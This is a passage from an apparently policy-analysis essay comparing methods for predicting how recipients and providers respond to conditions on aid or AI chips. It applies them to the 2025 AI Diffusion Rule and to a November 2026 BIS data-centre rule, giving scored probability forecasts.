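The World Bank's Poverty and Social Impact Analysis estimates how a proposed reform would affect different groups, especially the poor. Suppose a government plans to raise the price of electricity by 5 cents a unit. A poor household that uses 100 units a month and earns $100 would pay $5 more, or 5 per cent of its income, while a richer one that uses 400 units and earns $2,000 would pay $20 more, or 1 per cent. The analysts might recommend paying poor households $5 a month in compensation. This method is best at judging social viability, and a similar study for chips could estimate what builders, data-centre operators and their customers would lose. It is less useful for judging whether a large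 factory can persuade parliament to reject the price rise. A government that wants the reform can also distort the study by choosing favourable assumptions or commissioning it after the decision.

Analysts who use political economy analysis study power more directly. They interview officials, companies and opposition groups to find out who can block a decision, what each would lose, and what might change their minds. They can discover that a minister who supports a condition in public has no authority over the agency that must enforce it. But the people they interview have their own aims. A negotiator who wants easier terms may claim that parliament will never accept the current ones, even if it would.

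The provider's staff may not want an honest answer either. Dollar and Svensson quote a former chief economist of the Swedish aid agency, who wrote that aid agencies reward staff for how much money they transfer, and that most of those responsible have moved on before anyone evaluates the results.

Governments often publish a draft rule and invite comments, which is a good way to find technical mistakes and costs that officials have overlooked. For example, a data-centre operator might point out that its contracts don't let it ask who its customers' customers are. BIS, however, is taking comments on its November 2026 rule after putting it into force, so any resulting changes will come when companies already have to follow the rule.

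The companies with the best information about a rule's cost also have the strongest reason to misreport it. Those that oppose the rule may overstate the cost in their comments, and those that want a government's favour may understate it. For example, an operator might say that checking its customers will cost $10 million a year when it already spends $8 million on checks that its bank and insurer require, so the rule would add only $2 million. Officials can ask for separate figures for existing and new work, and compare the claim with what the company tells its investors.

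A provider can avoid relying on such claims by piloting the condition with a few recipients. Pilots can show how long checks take and whether monitoring equipment works. G42's plan to track its chips could serve as a pilot, but G42 is wealthy, volunteered and badly wants to keep its access, so officials would learn little from it about a small operator that had no choice. Recipients may also behave unusually well while they know that officials are deciding whether to extend the scheme. A public computing programme could get better evidence by randomly choosing which successful applicants face the condition and comparing them with the rest.

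Surveys reach more people, but answers about hypothetical rules can be misleading. Participants in the minimum-effort experiments, for example, overstated how much control would discourage them. Companies are also unlikely to admit that they would cheat.

Researchers can partly solve this last problem by having each respondent secretly toss a coin, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. No single answer incriminates anyone, because any "yes" may be due to the coin. If 60 per cent say yes to a question about evading a rule, about 50 per cent did so because of the coin. The other 10 per cent came from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20 per cent of that half admitted to evasion, and this is the estimate for all respondents. However, the method needs hundreds of respondents, and there are far fewer frontier developers.

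A provider can also ask a panel of forecasters how likely an event is, such as the repeal of a rule by a given date. Forecasters can consider elections, wars and scandals, which a study of compliance costs would miss. In forecasting tournaments on world events, some people have been consistently more accurate than others, and averaging many forecasts has usually improved accuracy. Most tournament questions concern events within about a year, and there seems to be no comparable record for conditions on compute. Panel members with a stake in the result might also skew their forecasts to influence the provider, for instance by saying that a rule they dislike is certain to fail. Scoring each person's past forecasts makes this easier to spot.

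Of these methods, only forecasting panels routinely produce a number that anyone can later check against the outcome. Impact studies and political analyses usually end in recommendations, and there is little systematic evidence about how often their judgements prove correct.

### The AI Diffusion Rule, as it looked in January 2025

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule is a useful case because its main terms were public from the start and the outcome is known. The assessment below covers recipients' outside options, their compliance costs, who would lose in each recipient country, and the chance of detection. It uses only what could have been known in January 2025, so it excludes the European Commission's plan for AI gigafactories, announced in February, and Trump's chip deals in the Gulf, announced in May.

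| Question | What was public in January 2025 | Reasonable judgement at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Outside options | No rival matched Nvidia's best chips for training large models, but a new US president was about to take office | Large buyers could not easily switch supplier, but they could wait |
| Compliance costs | Most countries had a cap of about 50,000 H100s for three years, and companies that wanted more had to meet security standards | Low for most countries, high for a few ambitious ones |
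| Losers in recipient countries | Approved American cloud companies could build abroad without using up a country's cap | Local data-centre companies and state-backed AI companies would lose most |
| Chance of detection | Few companies sell the best chips, but small orders did not count towards the cap | High for large shipments, low for groups of small buyers |

The losers differed by country. In the UAE, they would have included G42, which has state backing and so could expect the government to defend its interests. In Malaysia, local operators might have lost business to American cloud companies, while builders and landowners still gained from the Americans' data centres. In Poland, the rule mainly hurt the government's standing by ranking the country below Germany.

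The rule also left an obvious gap. Each buyer could import about 1,700 H100s a year that didn't count towards the national cap, so thirty buyers could import 51,000 in a single year, more than the cap allowed over all three years. BIS would have had difficulty telling whether the buyers were really separate companies or one company using thirty names.

An assessor with these answers would probably have predicted that most countries would comply easily, a few rich ones would bargain for exceptions, and some buyers would split their orders. These predictions were never tested, because BIS did not enforce the rule. Predicting the protests from Nvidia and the European Commission wouldn't count as a success either, since both had already objected in January.

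The four questions are all about recipients, so an assessor who asked only those would have missed the most important event, the provider's decision to abandon the rule. The assessor should also have asked who in Washington could reverse the rule and what they would gain. The facts needed to answer were available. The administration that wrote the rule had a week left in office, companies did not have to comply until May, and the leading American chip maker opposed it.

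The repeal was less predictable than it looks in hindsight. Trump had restricted chip sales to Chinese companies in his first term, and in January 2025 he might well have kept the rule or tightened it. A sensible forecaster could have put the chance of repeal within six months at 30 per cent or at 70. People who know the outcome can't say with confidence what they would have guessed, so this example illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

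For a fairer test, researchers would give documents from January 2025 to people who don't know what happened next and ask them for probabilities. Such people are hard to find among experts on chip exports, so researchers could remove the names of countries and companies or use less well-known rules. They should also try the extra question about the provider on other cases, because a question chosen to fit one outcome will always seem to explain it.

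### Predictions for the November 2026 rule

The rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies allows a proper test because its outcome is still unknown. The predictions in the table are illustrations, and their probabilities are rough judgements made in early December 2026 without a panel or statistical model.

| Question | Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Outside options | By 31 December 2027, DeepSeek or Moonshot states that it trained a new flagship model entirely on Chinese chips | 35% |
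| Compliance costs | By 30 June 2027, BIS raises the computing threshold or extends the February deadline for existing data centres | 30% |
| Losers in recipient countries | By 30 June 2027, BIS exempts some Malaysian or Singaporean companies from the licence requirement for their country | 25% |
| Chance of detection | By 31 December 2027, US authorities announce a penalty or criminal charge for breaking the data-centre rule | 20% |
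| Whether the provider keeps the rule | On 19 November 2027, the licence requirement for data centres is still in force | 80% |

Huawei's next chips are due early in 2027, which gives Chinese developers time to train a large model on them, but this takes extra engineering, so they may not succeed by the end of that year. BIS could plausibly change the threshold or the deadline, because operators have to investigate their customers' customers and it might accept that some need longer. An exemption for Singapore or Malaysia would follow the example of the UAE, but as recently as November BIS named both countries as diversion risks.

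The figure for penalties is low because such cases move slowly, as the Megaspeed investigation did. This prediction is also the hardest to interpret, because a lack of penalties by the end of 2027 could mean either that operators obeyed the rule or that investigators failed to catch those who didn't.

The rule itself seems likely to last the year. Unlike the Diffusion Rule, it comes from an administration with two years left in office. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, so the company is probably less able to lobby against it. Morrison Foerster notes that observers expect Congress to watch closely how the administration handles chip diversion, which would make a quiet repeal awkward.

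Trump could give up the rule in a trade deal with Beijing, or a court could decide that BIS lacks the authority for it. WilmerHale reports that the outgoing Congress described the remote-access bill BIS had backed as expanding the agency's powers. An operator could cite that description as evidence that existing law doesn't grant those powers.

Anyone can check these predictions against official announcements and the developers' own technical reports. A common way to score them is to square the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always forecasts 50 per cent scores 0.25.

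As with the loans, the forecasts should be compared with a simple baseline, such as a forecast that nothing will change, which gives the first four events a 0 per cent chance and the rule's survival 100 per cent. If nothing changes, the baseline scores a perfect 0, while the forecasts in the table average 0.07. If BIS repeals the rule and none of the other events happens, the baseline averages 0.20 and the forecasts 0.19. Five predictions are too few to separate skill from luck, so a provider would need to record and score forecasts for many conditions before relying on them.
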